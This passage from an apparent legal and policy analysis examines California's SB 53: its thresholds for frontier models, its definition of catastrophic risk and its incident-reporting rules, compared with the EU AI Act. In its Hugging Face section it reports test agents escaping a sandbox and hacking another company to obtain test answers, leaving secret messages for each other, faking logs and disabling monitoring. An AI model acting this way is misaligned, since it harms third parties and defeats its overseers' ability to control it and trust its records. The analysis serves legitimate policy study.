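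This is a good answer to the worry about catching too many models, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the line, which the filter never catches. The EU can bring such models under its rules by designation, but California has no way to do so. Singer and Phillips-Robins again give DeepSeek as an example, this time on safety grounds. US government testers found its models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models.

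The California Legislature recognized this gap in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. Such risk may come soon. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If a leading model can do something dangerous, a downloadable one can probably do it about seven months later. Some of those models may exceed 10^26 operations themselves, but a developer with a more efficient training method may not need that much compute.

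Brookings reports a different worry, which seems overstated, that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff" and companies will stop just short of them. A company couldn't stay below $500 million by splitting into parts under common control, because affiliates' revenue counts. A developer could hold a training run to 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and judging by GPT-5, that needn't ruin the model. But a leading lab would give up a competitive advantage to avoid some paperwork and fines of at most $1 million per violation.

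### Is revenue the right second test?

A lab that has raised billions but sells little has only the lighter duties, even if it trains one of the world's most capable models and uses it only internally. It does not have to publish a safety framework or submit summaries of the risks from internal use, the duties that would matter most for such a company.

Supporters reply that the line protects small firms. Anthropic praised SB 53 for "exempting smaller companies from unnecessary regulatory burdens". The trouble is that the compute line already exempts nearly all of them. The only firms that the revenue line helps are those that can afford a training run costing something like $100 million, and a firm like that can afford to write a safety framework. (Anthropic gets no exemption itself, but some of its future competitors might.)

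The argument for the revenue line will get stronger with time. Epoch AI's median projection is more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030, and as computing gets cheaper, some of them will come from firms that really are small. A second test would be reasonable then, but it isn't clear that revenue is the right one, because a developer's sales are a poor guide to how dangerous its model is.

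An alternative is to regulate companies instead of models, for example by covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal included a spending test of about that size. One reason to prefer a spending test is that much of the important work happens outside the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A spending test would have captured that growth, even though the size of the final run would have suggested that OpenAI was slowing down. A company-level rule would also cover poor security and risky internal use without anyone having to decide which model was responsible.

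The objection to a company-level test is that it would miss a small developer with an efficient and dangerous model, a case the compute line already handles badly. A private company's research budget would also be about as hard for outsiders to check as its compute. SB 53 already works partly at the company level, since a large frontier developer has to publish one framework for the whole company. Adding a spending test alongside the revenue test would capture rich labs with few sales, and it would be simpler than replacing the compute line.

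In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the California report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) commended the idea that different policies merit different criteria for inclusion. SB 53 does this a little, because its whistleblower rules extend to risks from smaller models. It could reasonably go further and require serious incidents to be reported for models trained with far less than 10^26 operations, since that duty places little burden on developers when nothing goes wrong.

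### The annual review and the other states

The Legislature expected the compute and revenue lines to become outdated. Under section 22757.14, the Department of Technology must advise every year on whether the law should change what counts as a frontier model, a frontier developer or a large frontier developer, and if so, how. According to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, the purpose is to keep those definitions current with technology, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The definition of catastrophic risk is not among those the department must consider updating.

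The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, along with the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also weigh advance notice, simplicity and outside verification, the factors that the July draft had set for the Attorney General. A compute threshold is simple and gives advance notice, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the arguments over GPT-4.5 show. Requiring developers to disclose their compute totals, even confidentially to the state, would solve much of the verification problem without changing the threshold.

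The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the register listed none as filed in August 2026. Reason Foundation doubts the department can persuade the Legislature to act on its advice. Legislators may also have bigger changes to consider, since the Governor recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies.

The Legislature wrote both the compute and revenue thresholds into SB 53, so the state agencies implementing the law have little room to decide which companies it covers. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing the law, still lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

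A company outside California's definitions might still fall within another state's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California with New York and Illinois as states that have enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's thresholds now largely match California's. The RAISE Act, as passed by New York's legislature in June 2025, already had the 10^26 compute threshold, along with a test of more than $100 million in computing costs. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed to replace the cost test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. There is less evidence that Illinois uses the same thresholds. *Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring the state's framework, but that doesn't establish that the numbers match.

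## What counts as catastrophic: the harm line tested in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) describes it as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an outsider's systems entirely on their own. A California official said that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. Whether the official is right depends on how the reporting rule uses the definition of catastrophic risk.

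### What developers must report

A frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
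- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

Each kind of reportable incident depends on either a physical injury or the definition of catastrophic risk. For stolen weights and loss of control, a single injury is enough, even one no more serious than a broken arm. If no one is injured, a developer needn't report stolen weights, even if a foreign intelligence service has copied the most capable model in the world.

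Harm from a catastrophic risk presumably has to exceed the full threshold for casualties or damage. A lawyer could argue that a failed attempt at mass murder also counts, but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take the stricter reading. They also note that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way as California, so any gap in California's rule probably exists in those states too.

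The 24-hour rule for emergencies doesn't help much, because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The event must first qualify as a critical safety incident, and only deception can qualify before any harm has happened.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have had no internet access. Agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face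 disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role five days later.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. No court has ruled on the question, so anything beyond Snow's statement is interpretation of the text. That interpretation also assumes that the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is likely for OpenAI's newest ones.

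The conduct easily fits the definition of catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told them to attack Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's researchers were providing "meaningful" oversight of the test. The agents also evaded their developer's control, which the statute lists separately.

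However, the harm was far too small to count as harm from a catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena describe limited monetary harm and no physical injury. That also rules out reporting the hack as a loss of control, although OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense.

It is much less clear whether the agents met the deception requirement, which is that they used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research group METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like an attempt to deceive whoever reads them. Snow spoke before METR published this.

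The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception applies only to deception, and only in tests meant to produce it. Mission Local makes it sound broader by describing the reporting rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

The hardest condition is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because a break-in with little damage falls far short of mass casualties, and most improvements in capability increase the potential for harm. One argument that it did is that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a real company for days without their developer noticing, and the same attack could have done far more damage to a hospital system or a payment network.

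The statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase in catastrophic risk. If the baseline is what OpenAI believed about its models and containment before July, the incident demonstrated a material increase. On balance, the faked logs make the case for reporting slightly stronger than the case against, though a court could reasonably agree with Snow.

A later discovery may fit the deception rule better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the Attorney General pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were not part of a test of deception. The public can't find out from the state whether OpenAI reported this, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 1 January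 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly anonymised summaries of the reports.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the hack fell outside the state's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules. That goes further than Snow did and is probably too sweeping. Besides reporting incidents, a large frontier developer must follow its own safety framework, which must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. If OpenAI broke its framework during the test, it broke SB 53 whether or not the hack was reportable.

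The framework duties have already caused one dispute. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control.

### Proposals and a lawsuit

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and it wants developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin reports that such incidents would be cases in which a model's actions could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information.

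SB 53 already covers much of the first part. A catastrophic risk can come from a model's development as well as its release, and an incident report must state whether internal use was involved. One small gap is that a model partway through training may not have reached 10^26 operations yet. The main obstacle in the Hugging Face case was the harm threshold. OpenAI's definition would remove that obstacle because it requires neither an injury nor a particular amount of damage.

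The definition is narrow in other ways. Mission Local, citing Reuters, reports that autonomous agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May. That might not qualify if no confidential information was at risk. The California Attorney General alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. That wouldn't qualify because OpenAI isn't a third party.

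Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the hack. He may be right, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and didn't require an injury. But the event still had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about a break-in with little damage.

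Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites the bans on unfair competition in section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and the public nuisance provision in section 3494 of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is roughly a condition that endangers or disrupts a whole community, and Bonta argues that OpenAI created one by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

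SB 53 could still matter because Section 17200 covers any "unlawful" business practice, so a claim under it can rest on a breach of another statute. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and broke its own internal policies, which resembles conduct that SB 53 forbids. But the older laws have clear advantages for Bonta because they don't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk and they let a court order a company to change its behaviour. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines.

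A coalition of attorneys general from other states also relied on laws that aren't specific to AI. Its letter to OpenAI cited consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

On 18 November California's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations for stronger AI safety laws. According to the Governor's announcement, the recommendations would expand incident reporting and have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would extend duties far beyond large frontier developers. None of the headline recommendations changes the compute, revenue or harm threshold, but legislators could hardly expand mandatory reporting without rewriting "critical safety incident" or adding another category. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move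 quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The yearly review that California requires doesn't cover the harm threshold or the definition of "critical safety incident", so new legislation matters more for these than for the compute and revenue thresholds. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but that isn't really true of the harm threshold.

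### The EU's broader terms

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

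The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, names four systemic risks that its signatories must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

SB 53 has no counterpart to the Code's manipulation risk. It also defines cyber risk more narrowly than the Code, which includes models that help human attackers. But SB 53 names murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model. The Code doesn't single these out, though its signatories must look for systemic risks beyond those it lists.

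For reporting, the Act uses a separate term, "serious incident", which doesn't depend on systemic risk. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to someone's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, and gives signatories five days to submit an initial report on such a breach.

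| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU Act or Code? |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model helps a terrorist kill 200 people with a pathogen | Yes | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, with no injuries | No | Yes, under the Code |
| Agents under test break into another company, as at Hugging Face | Disputed; a state official said no | Probably, if the model is on the EU market |
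| A chatbot contributes to 80 separate suicides | Probably not | Yes |
| A model's hiring advice breaks equality law for thousands of applicants | No | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer's monitors and increases catastrophic risk, without causing harm | Yes | Probably not |

California's law also covers models that a company never sells. The EU's rules generally apply to models on its market, so a company might not have to report a similar hack there if only an unreleased model was involved.

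### Arguments about the harm threshold

Arnold and Llerena argue that the threshold defeats the purpose of incident reporting. If developers report only after a mass-casualty event, the government will already know about it. In less obvious cases, a developer must first decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased, but answering those questions often requires an investigation.

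The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is fair, since too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones. But the report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use, and a report this short doesn't need such a high threshold. Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures, and base ordinary reporting on whether an incident reveals something new about dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. They also point out that relying on voluntary disclosure exposes open companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones.

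The single-incident rule has a similar weakness. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Each case may have been minor, and SB 53 has no way to add them together, even though 80 failures are much stronger evidence of weak safeguards than one. Defenders of the rule can reply that other laws are better suited to harm that builds up. For example, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users, without having to show a catastrophe. This reply works less well for repeated escapes than for harm to chatbot users, because the escapes matter mainly as a warning of something worse.

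Leaving discrimination off the list is easy to defend, because civil rights laws already cover biased decisions and a plan for preventing engineered epidemics would do little to stop them. Omitting manipulation is harder to defend. A model that persuaded many people to commit violence at once could cause the sudden mass harm SB 53 addresses, but persuasion counts only if it amounts to one of the listed crimes. The best reason for the omission is that manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion, and a vague entry could turn a safety law into a fight over political speech.

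"Material contribution" is easy to judge when agents carry out the whole attack, as they did at Hugging Face. It is much harder to judge when a would-be attacker gets help from a model, a textbook and a former colleague. California juries answer similar questions after accidents, when they decide whether something was a "substantial factor" in causing harm. But a developer has to answer before any harm occurs, usually by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. The results can vary a lot with the participants' skill and the time they have.

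Critics have also called the focus on extreme harm speculative. In 2024 eight California members of Congress described the concerns behind SB 1047 as "hypothetical", and two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local this year that they didn't regret opposing the bill. The Hugging Face hack weakens this objection because it was an unsupervised cyberattack, one of the things SB 53 lists. But it came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is.

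One way to handle that uncertainty is to calculate the expected harm by multiplying the size of a possible harm by its probability. SB 53 sets its threshold by size alone and leaves probability to the word "material", which it doesn't define. This can produce odd results. A 10 percent chance of an incident causing $900 million in damage has an expected cost of $90 million, but that damage is too small to make it a catastrophic risk. A 0.1 percent chance of a $2 billion incident might count, even though its expected cost is only $2 million.

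Ranking the two by expected harm would be more sensible. But nobody can estimate the probability of an event such as an AI-assisted epidemic with much confidence, so developers could escape the law by choosing a low estimate. A fixed damage threshold is cruder, but it leaves them less room to do that.
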